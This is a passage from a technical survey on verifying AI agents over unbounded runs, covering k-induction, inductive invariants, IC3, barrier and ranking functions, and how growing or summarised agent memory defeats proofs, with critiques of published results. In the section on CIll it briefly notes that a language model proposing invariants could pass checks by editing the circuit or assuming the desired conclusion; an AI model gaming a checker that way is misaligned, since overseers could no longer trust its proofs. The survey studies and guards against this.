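The same pattern appears in hardware circuits that delay a signal. A latch holds a bit until the next clock tick. A chain of latches, called a shift register, moves each bit one place along at every tick and drops the last one, just as a sliding window does with observations. Sheeran and colleagues report that the length of the longest chain of latches in a circuit is usually a lower bound on the k that a proof needs. They recommend starting there instead of at k = 1, because failed attempts at the step case take much longer than successful ones. For an agent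 with a window of w observations, the corresponding starting point would be w + 1.

Their experiments at the chip company Xilinx give some idea of how much computation k-induction takes. The researchers checked that optimised circuits always gave the same output as separate descriptions of what the circuits should do. Ordinary induction was enough for several plain counters. They then gave an 11-bit counter pipeline stages, each of which delays the output by holding it in extra latches. With one, two and three stages, the proofs had to assume 3, 7 and 11 safe states and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds, so the required k grew faster than the delay. Sheeran and colleagues attributed the long running times to how they had expressed the property, and expected to reduce them.

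Govind V K and colleagues found a steeper increase in running time on a family of benchmarks called "shift". These circuits encode the question of whether, for two binary numbers x and y, x + y can equal x shifted one place to the left. They are not shift registers, despite the name. The number of bits in x is analogous to the length of a window because it equals the required k. As the numbers got longer, the running time of plain k-induction grew exponentially.

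Their own program, kAvy, took almost the same time at every length. It uses k-induction to guide its search for a stronger property that ordinary induction can prove. On these benchmarks, it found a small one after exploring two steps of the circuit. A large k can therefore mean that the property leaves out a useful fact, rather than that the proof needs a long history.

In practice, k-induction works mainly for small k. Govind V K and colleagues note that the solver's queries become very hard as k rises, and that methods that search for a stronger property have mostly displaced it in hardware verification. Gurfinkel and Ivrii likewise describe it as limited to properties that a small k, such as 3 or 4, can establish. Flushing a window of 100 observations would require at least 101 safe states, and for a neural agent each transition adds another copy of the network.

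### Aurora and its window of ten observations

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) brought k-induction to neural agents with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The previous version relied on bounded model checking. It could find violations, but it could prove important properties only under strong assumptions, such as that every run ends within a few steps. The new version alternates between a bounded check and a k-induction query, raising k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time.

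Their main example is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If the computer sends too fast, the connection becomes congested and loses data. Aurora looks at a window of its last ten observations, each made up of three measurements:

- how quickly the delay is changing;
- the current delay compared with the lowest delay so far;
- the rate at which data leaves the sender compared with the rate at which it arrives.

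These 30 numbers pass through a single hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and 0 keeps it the same.

The verifier makes k copies of the network and requires the windows of neighbouring copies to agree on the nine observations they share. This shrinks the search because the solver can't choose each window independently.

The properties were liveness claims, such as "if conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its rate". To prove such a claim, whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states in which the network never makes the desired decision. If there are none, Aurora makes that decision at least once in every k steps while the conditions last. A query about a few steps therefore gives a guarantee for runs of any length.

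Amir and colleagues reported two such proofs. Proving the claim about excellent conditions took a few seconds at k = 2. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when conditions stay poor took about 4.5 hours at k = 5. These values of k are far below the 11 needed to flush the window, because the solver can't choose an unreachable memory in this model. Amir and colleagues count every state as an allowed start, which makes every window reachable by definition. Their reason is that a congestion controller should reach a good sending rate from any starting point.

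Allowing every state as a start suits an agent that should recover from any state, but not most agents that have to keep a record. The purchasing agent, for example, could then start at (100, 0), which would make the budget claim false. Allowing every state as a start also makes induction unnecessary for safety claims. A property of single states then holds in every run only if it holds in every state, so checking each state individually is enough.

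### A proof of the wrong formula

The k = 5 result does not hold. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) introduces Reinfier, another verifier that supports k-induction, and uses it to recheck the Aurora properties. Reinfier falsified the claim about poor conditions, which whiRL had reported as proved. Yang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL, and they report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake.

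The claim may still be true. Yang and colleagues' published encoding accepts a finite path of undesirable decisions, with no repeated state, as a counterexample to an "eventually" claim. But Aurora might lower its rate on the next step, so such a path leaves the claim unproved but not refuted. Refuting it requires a lasso. A window of ten identical observations at which Aurora doesn't lower its rate would provide one, because the same observation could keep arriving for ever.

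Yang and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the claim does hold. In the original claim, "poor" means that data leaves the sender at 2 to 100 times the rate at which it arrives. They could prove the claim when they raised the lower end of this range to about 50. Aurora therefore responds to the most severe congestion, but its response to milder congestion remains in doubt.

The k = 2 result probably covers less than its description suggests. Amir and colleagues describe it as a proof that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions, but in Yang and colleagues' comparison, both tools returned "falsified" for that claim. The tools instead proved the weaker claim that Aurora doesn't stay at its current rate for ever. A controller that kept lowering its rate on an excellent connection would satisfy this claim.

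These problems arise outside the k-induction argument. A solver's proof covers only the formula it receives, so a mistake in writing the formula can go unnoticed through hours of correct computation. Yang and colleagues designed a concise language for stating properties, partly to make such mistakes less likely. Their tool, Reinfier, can also run several verification programs on the same question, which guards against a bug in one of them but not against an incorrectly written property.

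### Pensieve and a docking spacecraft

Amir and colleagues also used whiRL 2.0 on Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the resolution of streamed video. The video is downloaded in chunks, and Pensieve's inputs include the download times and speeds of the last eight. They tried to prove that Pensieve lowers the resolution before the download finishes if this history shows poor conditions. The earlier tool had found no violation but couldn't prove the property. whiRL 2.0 proved it with k = 1 in about 20 minutes.

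That proof assumes that each chunk contains 4 seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The viewer therefore watches each chunk at least as fast as the next one arrives. If a chunk took 20 seconds, the proof would not apply, even though the slower download would be a stronger reason to lower the resolution. Every download also ends eventually, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on runs that never end.

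*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) later applied k-induction to a controller that steers a spacecraft towards a docking target in two dimensions. The paper describes finding a ranking function as the usual way to prove arrival by k-induction. A ranking function gives each state a value that falls as the run goes on and can't fall for ever. The paper instead checks a simpler property, that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards the target. It divides the possible states into regions and runs a neural-network verifier on each, raising k until the proof succeeds, k reaches a preset maximum or time runs out. Splitting the states keeps each query manageable, and a successful proof covers every state in the region, whether or not a real flight would reach it. But the property doesn't guarantee docking, because a spacecraft that starts moving towards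 its target may still turn away later.

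## Finding a set of states the agent never leaves

Plain k-induction fails on the purchasing agent because the step case may start from a state with a false memory, such as (100, 0). A verifier can prove a stronger claim that rules out such states, instead of assuming a longer run of safe states. One step of induction is then enough. The states that satisfy the stronger claim form an inductive invariant, a set that contains every starting state and that no transition leaves.

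### Three conditions

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give three conditions under which a set of states proves a safety property:

- The set contains every allowed start.
- No transition leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.
- Every state in the set satisfies the property.

Every run starts inside the set and no step leaves it, so all the run's states are in the set, however long the run lasts. By the third condition, they are all safe.

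For the purchasing agent, a suitable set is "s = m and m is at most 100". It contains the only starting state, (0, 0). Suppose the agent is in the set and proposes p. If m + p is at most 100, the purchase adds p to both numbers, so they stay equal and m stays within the limit. Otherwise nothing changes. The third condition also holds, because s equals m, which is at most 100, so s can't exceed 100.

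This proves the budget claim for runs of any length, using one copy of the transition rule. The bounded check needed 10 copies, and k-induction with the loop-free rule had to assume 101 safe states. The proof stays the same size if the budget is 1,000,000 or the prices include fractions, and it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses p.

An invariant may contain states that no run reaches. The looser set "s is at most m, and m is at most 100" includes (20, 60), where the agent has spent 20 but remembers spending 60. This set also meets all three conditions. The original claim, "s is at most 100", doesn't, because the agent can leave that set by making a purchase from (100, 0). The set must include every state the agent can reach and exclude every state from which it could overspend.

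Checking a proposed set takes one query for each condition. Finding such a set is harder, and Zhou and Tripakis note that the problem is undecidable in general. Every automatic method therefore either searches only certain kinds of sets or may never finish.

### Checking a proposed set for a neural controller

Even checking can be difficult when the transition rule includes a neural network. General-purpose solvers have difficulty with the size of the network, while specialised network verifiers can handle the size but usually can't represent the environment, especially if it is non-deterministic.

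Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the second condition into two queries. A network verifier first calculates limits on the controller's outputs for all inputs in the proposed set. A general solver then checks that the environment's next state stays in the set for every output within those limits. If the limits are too loose to show this, the program cuts the set into smaller boxes and repeats both queries on each box.

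The method was tested on an object moving in two dimensions that had to stay inside a rectangle. The proposed invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle, chosen by hand. The controllers had two layers of 32 to 1,024 units each, and the environment either followed each command exactly or scaled it by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. The split method settled all 18 cases in under six seconds each. A single query for the whole step timed out after an hour for every controller with more than 56 units per layer.

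In 17 of the 18 cases, the smaller rectangle was an invariant. In the other case, the program found states in the smaller rectangle from which the controller steers the object out. The controller could still be safe, since the object may still be inside the larger rectangle, and a different invariant might work.

These controllers have no memory, which keeps the number of boxes manageable. Each cut halves a box along every dimension, so a two-dimensional box becomes four. If the controller also had a hidden vector of 32 numbers, the same rule would split one box into 2^34, or about 17 billion. A more selective rule could avoid most of these cuts, but someone would still have to propose a range for each hidden number, which is hard because training doesn't give those numbers an obvious meaning. Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies and long horizons among the main open challenges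 for verifying learned policies.

### Filling in a template

One way to find an invariant automatically is to fix its form and search for the constants. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) does this for recurrent networks that don't interact with an environment. Its template gives each memory unit a lower and an upper limit, both proportional to the number of steps taken so far.

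One example of the method uses a network with one memory unit, which starts at 0. At each step, the network adds an input between −3 and 3 to its memory and replaces a negative result with 0. The result is both the output and the new memory. The property to verify is that the output stays below 16 for the first five steps, and the proposed invariant is that the memory at the start of step t is at most 3(t − 1).

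To check this without unrolling, Jacoby and colleagues build a snapshot network, which represents one step at an unspecified time t. The memory from the previous step becomes an ordinary input that may take any value the invariant allows, and t becomes another input. The snapshot network has only one more unit than the original, however many steps the claim covers, and a verifier for feed-forward networks can check it.

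The verifier checks whether the invariant still holds after a step and whether the output can reach 16 at any step from 1 to 5. The invariant still holds because, if the memory is at most 3(t − 1) at step t, adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is the limit for step t + 1. The output can't reach 16 because, even at step 5, the memory is at most 12 and the output at most 15.

The invariant is true at every step, but it proves the claim only up to step 5. At step 6 it allows an output of 18, and the real network produces 18 if every input is 3. So a proof by induction can still be limited to a fixed number of steps.

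In this example the claim itself fails at step 6, but the template can cause the same problem for a claim that stays true. Suppose a network's memory rises to 12 and never goes higher. The template can't represent "at most 12" because its upper limit keeps growing with t unless it is always 0. Eventually the limit is too loose to prove anything useful about the output.

For a single memory unit, the program finds the upper limit by binary search. If the unit's value can start a step within the limit and end above it, the program raises the limit. If it can't, but the limit is too loose to prove the claim, the program lowers the limit. The search ends when the program proves the claim or has almost no range left to try.

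The search is harder when a layer has several memory units, because they feed into each other. In one example, raising the second unit's limit from 0 to 2 per step invalidates a limit of 8 per step on the first. Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to choose all the limits together. The program has constraints for every time step, so the computation still depends partly on the horizon. But it covers only one layer at a time and was never the slowest part in their experiments.

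They compared their tool with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, on a small network that identifies speakers from their voices. Their tool answered a query spanning 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify timed out after 24 hours.

They then tested six larger speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 units, only a few of which had memory. In each query, the tool tried to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 could not make the runner-up speaker overtake the top-scoring one after a given number of steps, from 2 to 20. It succeeded in 1,919 of 2,850 queries, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive, so the networks may be vulnerable there, or the template may be too crude. The tool proved fewer claims at higher step counts because its limits on the units' values kept widening, while the actual values usually stopped growing.

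The size of the hidden state is another obstacle. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods are slow because their running times grow rapidly with the size of the hidden state and of the environment. The paper's own method estimates how often a policy fails instead of proving that it never does.

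### Growing and shrinking sets

A search can also work without a template, using the system's transitions to determine the set's shape. Hosseini and colleagues do this in two ways.

Their first search begins with the allowed starting states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow in one step. If a round adds nothing new, the set is closed, and it is the smallest possible invariant. For the purchasing agent, the set begins as (0, 0) and grows to include every state up to (10, 10), then (20, 20), and after ten rounds (100, 100). The eleventh round adds nothing, so the search has found "s = m and m is at most 100" without any hint. It works with fractional prices too, but a budget of 1,000,000 would take 100,000 rounds.

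In some safe systems, every round adds new states. Suppose a number x starts at 0 and becomes x/2 + 1 at each step. Its next values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always getting closer to 2. Every round adds a new value, even though "x is between 0 and 2" is a simple invariant.

The second search works in the opposite direction, starting with all states, including those that no run reaches, and repeatedly replacing the set with the states that can follow in one step. After t rounds, the set contains every state the system could be in t steps after any starting state. If all of these are safe, and no real run breaks the property in its first t steps, the property always holds.

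This search works well for systems in which the starting state has less and less effect on later states. Suppose the states of the same system are all the numbers from −10 to 10, although every run still starts at 0. The set shrinks to the numbers between −4 and 6 after one round, −1 and 4 after two, and 0.5 and 3 after three. So x is at most 3 from the third step onwards, whatever its starting value. A run from 0 takes the values 0, 1 and 1.5 before then, so three rounds are enough to prove that x never exceeds 3 in any run. The search fails on the purchasing agent because the agent can always propose 0, so every state can follow itself. The set therefore never shrinks, and it still contains states in which the agent has overspent.

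Hosseini and colleagues run both searches together, for up to a fixed number of rounds. Their printed procedure never tests the starting states themselves, so anyone who uses it needs to add that check. They applied it to Cart Pole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The claim was that the pole's tilt always stays below a limit and the cart always stays within 1 unit of the centre. They trained three recurrent policies and reported these results:

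| Tilt limit | One layer of 16 units | One layer of 32 units | Two layers of 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5° | Refuted, 3 s | Invariant found, 41 s | Invariant found, 10 s |
| 6° | Refuted, 2 s | Timeout | Invariant found, 5 s |
| 9° | Refuted, 2 s | No invariant reported, 7,571 s | Invariant found, 9 s |
| 18° | Refuted, 2 s | Timeout | Invariant found, 12 s |

They conclude that the two-layer policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. If that is right, they found a proof in seconds that holds for an agent with memory over any number of steps, but the published details are inconsistent with each other.

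The results for the 32-unit policy contradict each other. A policy that keeps the tilt below 4.5 degrees also keeps it below 18, so the proof for 4.5 degrees should cover the other three rows. The growing sets don't depend on the tilt limit, so that search should stabilise after the same number of rounds in every row.

The two-layer policy's proofs at the three tighter limits have a different problem. They come from the shrinking search, which stopped in its first round. The printed procedure stops there only if every state of the environment already satisfies the claim. But the cart's position can range from −4.8 to 4.8, and the claim requires it to be within 1 of the centre. The software may have started from a smaller set than the paper describes, but that would be sound only if no run could leave the smaller set. The printed claim also limits the tilt in only one direction, which may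 be a misprint. The Cart Pole results need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

### Learning from failed induction steps

*SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the IC3 algorithm, which builds an invariant from failed induction steps. When a step fails, IC3 searches for a fact that rules out the state from which it failed, instead of raising k as k-induction would.

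Bradley's *Understanding IC3* explains the idea with two numbers, x and y, that both start at 1. Each step adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y. The claim is that y is always at least 1. Induction fails because the solver can start from x = −1 and y = 1, which leads to y = 0. The fact that x is at least 0 excludes that state, and ordinary induction proves it. Using this fact, induction can also prove the original claim. For the purchasing agent, the failed step from (100, 0) would similarly point to the missing fact that s = m.

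Sometimes a step is guaranteed to preserve two facts only if both hold beforehand. If each step replaces both x and y with x + y, then "x is at least 0" and "y is at least 1" both remain true if they start out true together, but either one can become false if the other doesn't hold. Many systems need larger groups of facts like this, which are hard to find one at a time.

IC3 deals with this by first proving facts for a limited number of steps. It keeps a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, F_k. F₀ contains the allowed starting states, and each later set F_i contains every state reachable within i steps, usually along with some that aren't. The algorithm looks for a state in F_k that is one step from a violation and tries to exclude it by showing that no state in the previous set leads to it. If one does, the algorithm tries to exclude that predecessor first. If the chain of predecessors goes back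 to an allowed starting state, the agent can actually reach the violation.

When IC3 excludes a state, it also tries to exclude similar ones. A state in a circuit is a long list of bits, and the algorithm drops bits from the description as long as the exclusion remains provable. If only three bits matter, it excludes every state with the same values for those bits. It then tests whether each exclusion also holds in later sets. Once two neighbouring sets are identical, no transition leads out of that set, and it is an inductive invariant. For a system with finitely many states, the algorithm always ends with either an invariant or a real violation.

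Each query covers a single transition, however many sets the algorithm has built. On one circuit, IC3 built 119 sets and answered about 753,000 queries in three minutes. The resulting proof had 1,723 facts. Bradley entered the program in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, where it came third. It did not solve 105 circuits within the limit of 15 minutes each. In a later test, twelve copies that shared their facts ran for an hour on each of these circuits and proved 16 more, not counting a group of Intel circuits that Bradley tested separately.

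IC3 was designed for circuits, so it isn't guaranteed to finish on an agent whose hidden state consists of real numbers. Each of its facts must also have the form "at least one of these bits has a particular value." The equation s = m is easy to write in this form, because two facts per bit make the numbers equal and a budget of 100 needs only seven bits.

Sums are much harder. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small circuit whose proof depends on the equation r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄. Because of carrying, each bit of a sum depends on all the lower bits, so the number of facts needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. A proof about an agent could need such an equation if the agent paid from two accounts and recorded its spending under two categories, since only the totals would have to match.

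### Invariants proposed by language models

A person or a language model can tell from the circuit's source code that the two sums are equal. Su and colleagues built their system, CIll, on this observation. After a failed induction step, a language model reads the source code, looks up the relevant signals and proposes new facts. A bounded check rejects any proposal that a short run violates, and IC3 and k-induction try to prove the rest. If they can't, the model receives the new failed step and revises its proposals.

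The language model doesn't have to be reliable. The solvers must prove the original claim and all the facts it depends on, so a bad proposal wastes time but can't make a false claim pass. The model could bypass this check by editing the circuit or adding the desired conclusion as an assumption, so Su and colleagues forbid both and count any run that does either as a failure.

CIll was tested on three open-source processors, using 222 checks that the processors follow their instruction set. Established tools, given five hours per check, proved 146. Of the checks that remained, CIll proved all 43 on two of the processors, although one proof exceeded the time limit. Most of its proofs needed between 2 and 30 proposed facts. The checks on multiplication and division replaced those operations with simpler ones, and CIll failed when the real operations were used.

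It also failed on all 33 remaining checks for the third processor, which handles numbers one bit at a time and so takes many cycles for each instruction. A false proposal might not fail until almost 100 cycles into a run. The bounded check often couldn't search that far, so false proposals passed and the later induction attempts couldn't succeed. An agent whose mistakes take many steps to appear would cause the same problem.

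Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, measured how often such proposals are right. They gave six language models 109 hardware tasks, each with a circuit and a property to prove. Together, the models found provable invariants for 98 tasks when they could revise their answers after feedback, and for 90 when they couldn't. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94 with feedback, proposing 6,251 facts in the process. About 80% of these passed a 30-step bounded check, but only a third could be proved on their own by ordinary induction.

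The models also solved 27 of 31 tasks that at least one of three leading verification tools couldn't prove within ten minutes. The models had more trouble when a proof needed an extra fact about numeric overflow or uninitialized variables. Peled and colleagues warn that their circuits may not represent industrial ones, and that the models may have seen some of the examples in training.

The two projects differ on how much feedback helps. Peled and colleagues found that the models performed worse when shown counterexamples, possibly because the prompts became much longer. Su and colleagues first remove irrelevant signals from each counterexample and let the model choose which values to look up. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers extend the approach from circuits to protocols that coordinate several computers.

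All these methods start from a written description of the system. They should suit the accounting code around an agent, where a language model can read the budget test and propose that s equals m. A trained network's hidden vector is harder to handle, because the only description of what it stores is the network's weights.

### Barrier functions and ranking functions

An invariant can also be defined by a function that assigns a number to each state. A barrier function is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every bad state, and no transition takes it from 0 or below to above 0. The states where it is at most 0 therefore form an inductive invariant. For the purchasing agent, the larger of s − m and m − 100 is a barrier function. It is at most 0 exactly when s is at most m and m is at most 100, which is the looser invariant from earlier.

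Engineers mainly use barrier functions for systems that change continuously, where the third condition becomes a limit on the function's rate of change. The function can be a neural network. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites 2021 work by Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate on finding such networks automatically. Training on sample states produces only a candidate, so a solver still has to check the conditions for every state.

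A barrier function proves a safety property. Its counterpart for liveness properties is a ranking function, which must keep falling until the run reaches the goal. For the earlier purchasing agent, which must propose at least 1, the ranking function 91 − s proves that the spend s eventually reaches 91, because each purchase lowers the function by at least 1. The proof examines only single steps, whereas a bounded check has to unroll 91 steps.

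The ranking function also needs an invariant. In the state (0, 100), the agent has spent nothing but remembers spending its whole budget, so it refuses every purchase and 91 − s stays at 91 forever. No run reaches this state, but a proof has to exclude it. The exact invariant, s = m, excludes it. The looser one, which allows s to be less than m, includes it, so it is strong enough to prove the safety claim but too weak to prove that 91 − s decreases.

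In the 2025 conference paper *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues train a single network to do both jobs. The network gives each state a whole number, and the states at or below a threshold form the invariant. An automaton that recognises violations runs alongside the system, and a run violates the specification only if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Within the invariant, the number must never rise, and it must fall by at least 1 whenever the run leaves a marked state. Since the number can fall only finitely many times, no run can violate the specification.

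The program alternates between learning and checking. One solver chooses whole-number weights for a neural network so that it meets the conditions on a small collection of sample states and transitions. Another solver looks for a counterexample among all possible transitions. If it finds one, the program adds it to the samples and repeats the process. If no weights fit the samples, the program makes the network larger. The simplest version, a linear function with no hidden units, completed 48% of the tasks, and allowing larger networks raised this to 87%.

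The systems in these tasks were circuits from 11 textbook-style hardware designs. The neural network was the proof, not the thing being verified. With five hours per task, Giacobbe and colleagues compared their program with several established model checkers, of which nuXmv solved the most tasks overall:

| Type of specification | Tasks | Giacobbe and colleagues | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 |
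| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| Both together | 209 | 172 | 154 |

Their method therefore has an advantage only for claims that need a ranking function, since older tools solved every task involving pure safety claims. It doesn't support dynamic data structures, which grow and shrink as a program runs, so it can't yet handle an agent that appends each step to a transcript.

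## What growing memory does to the proofs

The proofs so far cover memories of a fixed size, such as a counter, a short window or a hidden vector. A language-model agent usually stores far more, and its memory often grows throughout a run. This growth makes each query larger and can remove the repeated states that completeness thresholds and loop searches depend on. Once the memory is too long for the model to read, the agent has to drop or shorten some of it, and a proof fails if it relied on a fact that is now missing.

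### Counting the contents of a memory

Suppose a language model reads a window of 1,000,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it works with, and has a vocabulary of 100,000. Each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so the window has (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 possible contents. Other memories compare as follows:

| Memory | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| The purchasing agent's remembered spend | 101 |
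| 64 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers | about 10^616 |
| 8,192 tokens from the same vocabulary | 10^40,960 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 10^5,000,000 |
| A transcript with no length limit | infinitely many |

An agent with a finite memory in a finite environment has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search up to its completeness threshold could in principle settle any claim about it. But a threshold anywhere near 10^5,000,000 steps is useless in practice.

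If the verifier treats the language model as an oracle that might output any token, the way a window works lowers one of the thresholds. New tokens can replace the whole window in 1,000,000 steps, so the window can get from any contents to any others in at most that many steps. This number is the window's diameter, and checking that many steps is enough to verify "always" claims about the window. "Eventually" claims depend on the longest path without a repeated state, which is still about 10^5,000,000 steps long, because a token ordering called a de Bruijn sequence takes the window through all possible contents exactly once.

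An oracle that might output anything could output any forbidden command. Considering only the choices the model would actually make rules out most paths, but those choices are hard to predict over a long run. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which use a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. It proves that fixed-size transformers with a window of a given length solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a proportional amount of tape. In the construction, the window acts as a queue. The model reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the other end, so the contents of the tape pass through the window repeatedly.

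In general, predicting whether such a model ever writes a particular token is therefore as hard as predicting what a computer with that much memory will do. All known general methods can take exponential time. k-induction doesn't avoid the problem, because flushing this window would take at least 1,000,001 consecutive safe states.

An invariant can depend on only a small part of the window. If a program keeps the purchasing agent's total in a reserved part that never slides out, s = m is as easy to check as before, whatever the rest of the window contains.

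### Transcripts that never repeat

An agent that adds every step to its transcript never returns to an earlier state, because the transcript is always longer than before. Paths without a repeated state therefore have no maximum length on which to base a threshold.

Searching for loops also fails when the purchasing agent keeps a transcript. If the agent proposes 0 forever, it never buys anything, but the search finds no lasso because each proposal adds another 0 to the transcript and so creates a new state. The loop-free rule in k-induction also stops helping. It excluded paths that idle at the false state (100, 0), but with a transcript those paths never repeat a state, so the step case again fails for every k.

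If nothing reads the transcript, the verifier can leave it out of the state and recover the loops, where the system returns to an earlier state. But a language-model agent reads its transcript at every step, so when the verifier unrolls the agent into one copy of the model per step, each copy takes a longer input than the last. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth copy reads 100,000 tokens, and the 100 copies together read about 5 million.

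Invariants still work for a growing transcript if the proof needs only a fixed fact about it. Suppose a program adds up the prices in the transcript before each purchase and uses the result as m. A suitable invariant is "the prices in the transcript add up to s, and s is at most 100". Each purchase adds the same amount to the transcript's total and to s, so one step of induction proves the budget claim for transcripts of any length.

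This proof relies on the program's arithmetic. If the language model does the adding, the verifier has to show that it never approves a purchase it should refuse, whatever transcript it reads. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied a basic form of this question. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, and the question is whether any text exists that it accepts. Acceptance can stand for any output that a rule forbids. The answers depend on the encoder's arithmetic and on the length of the text:

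- For a class of encoders that theorists commonly study, with exact arithmetic, the question is undecidable. It remains undecidable if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- With a limit on the text's length, it is decidable but hard. It is NP-complete if a limit of 1,000,000 tokens adds 1,000,000 to the size of the problem. If only the digits of the limit count, it is complete for NEXPTIME, a class in which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.
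- With a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, it is decidable for texts of any length, but can be at least as hard as anything in NEXPTIME.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that verification is also undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the kind language models use, if their precision is finite but has no upper limit. With an invariant, we only have to check one step instead of unrolling the whole run, but when the transcript keeps growing, even that check can be undecidable or too hard to carry out.

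### A summary that forgets the spending

Real models have a limited context window, so the transcript in the prompt can't grow indefinitely. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes several coding assistants that summarise the older text when the window is almost full. The agent's working memory then has a fixed maximum size, so it has finitely many possible states and can repeat one. But the transition rule now includes a step that rewrites the memory.

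Suppose the purchasing agent writes a summary at the end of step 50 and leaves out its spending, which resets m to 0. The state must also include a step counter, because the rule is different at step 50. Every run is safe through step 50, since the agent has followed the original rule until then. But suppose the agent spends 100 in its first ten steps and then proposes 0 until step 50. After the summary, its true spend is 100 and its remembered spend is 0. At step 51 it proposes 10, the purchase passes the test, and the true spend rises to 110.

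A bounded check must cover at least 51 steps to find the violation. The 10-step threshold from the original agent no longer applies, because the new system has states that take at least 50 steps to reach. k-induction doesn't wrongly certify the agent, because its step case fails for every k up to 51 and its base case finds the violation at k = 52.

Checking the invariant s = m reveals the problem in one query. Every ordinary step preserves the equation, but the summary breaks it, for example by changing the state from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The query would be the same size if the summary came after step 5,000,000, when a bounded check would need 5,000,001 steps to find the violation. If the agent wrote such a summary every 50 steps, it could spend 2,000 in its first 1,000 steps.

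In practice, when the agent summarizes usually depends on the length of the text rather than the step number, so a few long tool outputs can trigger a summary earlier. If every test run fits in the context window, the tests never exercise summarization, no matter how many runs there are.

If a language model writes the summary, a verifier that treats the model as an oracle must allow every value of m, including 0, so it reports the violation even if the model nearly always copies the total correctly. The proof works again if a program copies m into the new context. The program could also safely overstate the total, because the looser invariant only requires s to be at most m. The agent might then refuse purchases it could afford.

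Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs while still scoring well on overall recall. A high recall score is therefore weak evidence that the summary kept the particular number a proof depends on.

Summaries can also make an agent more reliable. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search that guesses and backtracks when a guess fails. Models that periodically replaced their working with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed once that working exceeded a certain length. Making these models larger helped, but increasing their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

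The Sudoku summaries work because a search can continue from its current position without a record of every failed guess. Brösamle and Eckstein also prove a general version of this advantage. A transformer simulating a Turing machine needs a context proportional to the machine's running time if it keeps all its working, but only to the amount of tape used if it summarises. The purchasing agent's summary fails because it leaves out some of the information that determines the next step.

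### Stores that bring old records back

An agent can instead move text out of the prompt and search for it later. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) present such a system, VerMem, in *Verifiable Memory*. Its state contains the task, a long-term store, the active context and a full history of the current task. The model that manages the memory receives at most 8,192 tokens of this state at a time. It can add, revise, delete or retrieve entries in the store, filter or summarise the active context, and restore earlier parts of the history.

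Despite its name, VerMem doesn't prove anything about the agent. Its "verifiers" score memory operations during training, and the finished system runs without them.

The 8,192-token view can hold finitely many different texts, but it is only part of the agent's state. Two agents can see the same text and behave differently later because their stores differ. The store and history can also keep growing, so the full state may never repeat.

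The system also keeps old errors that a sliding window would flush out. Filtering removes a false statement from the active context but not from the history, and the agent can restore it any number of steps later. Deletion from the long-term store is also "soft", so the entry stays in storage. For any k, k-induction would therefore have to consider a false record that returns after k safe steps.

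An invariant can cover every record at once. Suppose only a payment program can write purchase records, and it writes one after each successful payment. The claim "every purchase record describes a real payment" holds for an empty store, and each new record preserves it, so it holds for a store of any size.

The same argument fails for facts that can change. The record "the user's card is valid" may be true when the agent writes it and false a month later, although nobody has modified the store. The invariant has to include the expiry date, or the agent has to check the card again before using it.

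### Why no procedure can decide every case

Bounded verification of piecewise-linear neural agents is decidable, but unbounded verification is not. Hosseini and colleagues prove the undecidability in the longer version of their paper, using the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every Turing machine. If neural agents can imitate all Turing machines, then no procedure can decide every claim about neural agents, because it would also solve the halting problem.

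The system in the proof has one agent, controlled by a recurrent network. The agent's next observation is always just its last action, returned by the environment, so all the difficulty comes from the agent's memory.

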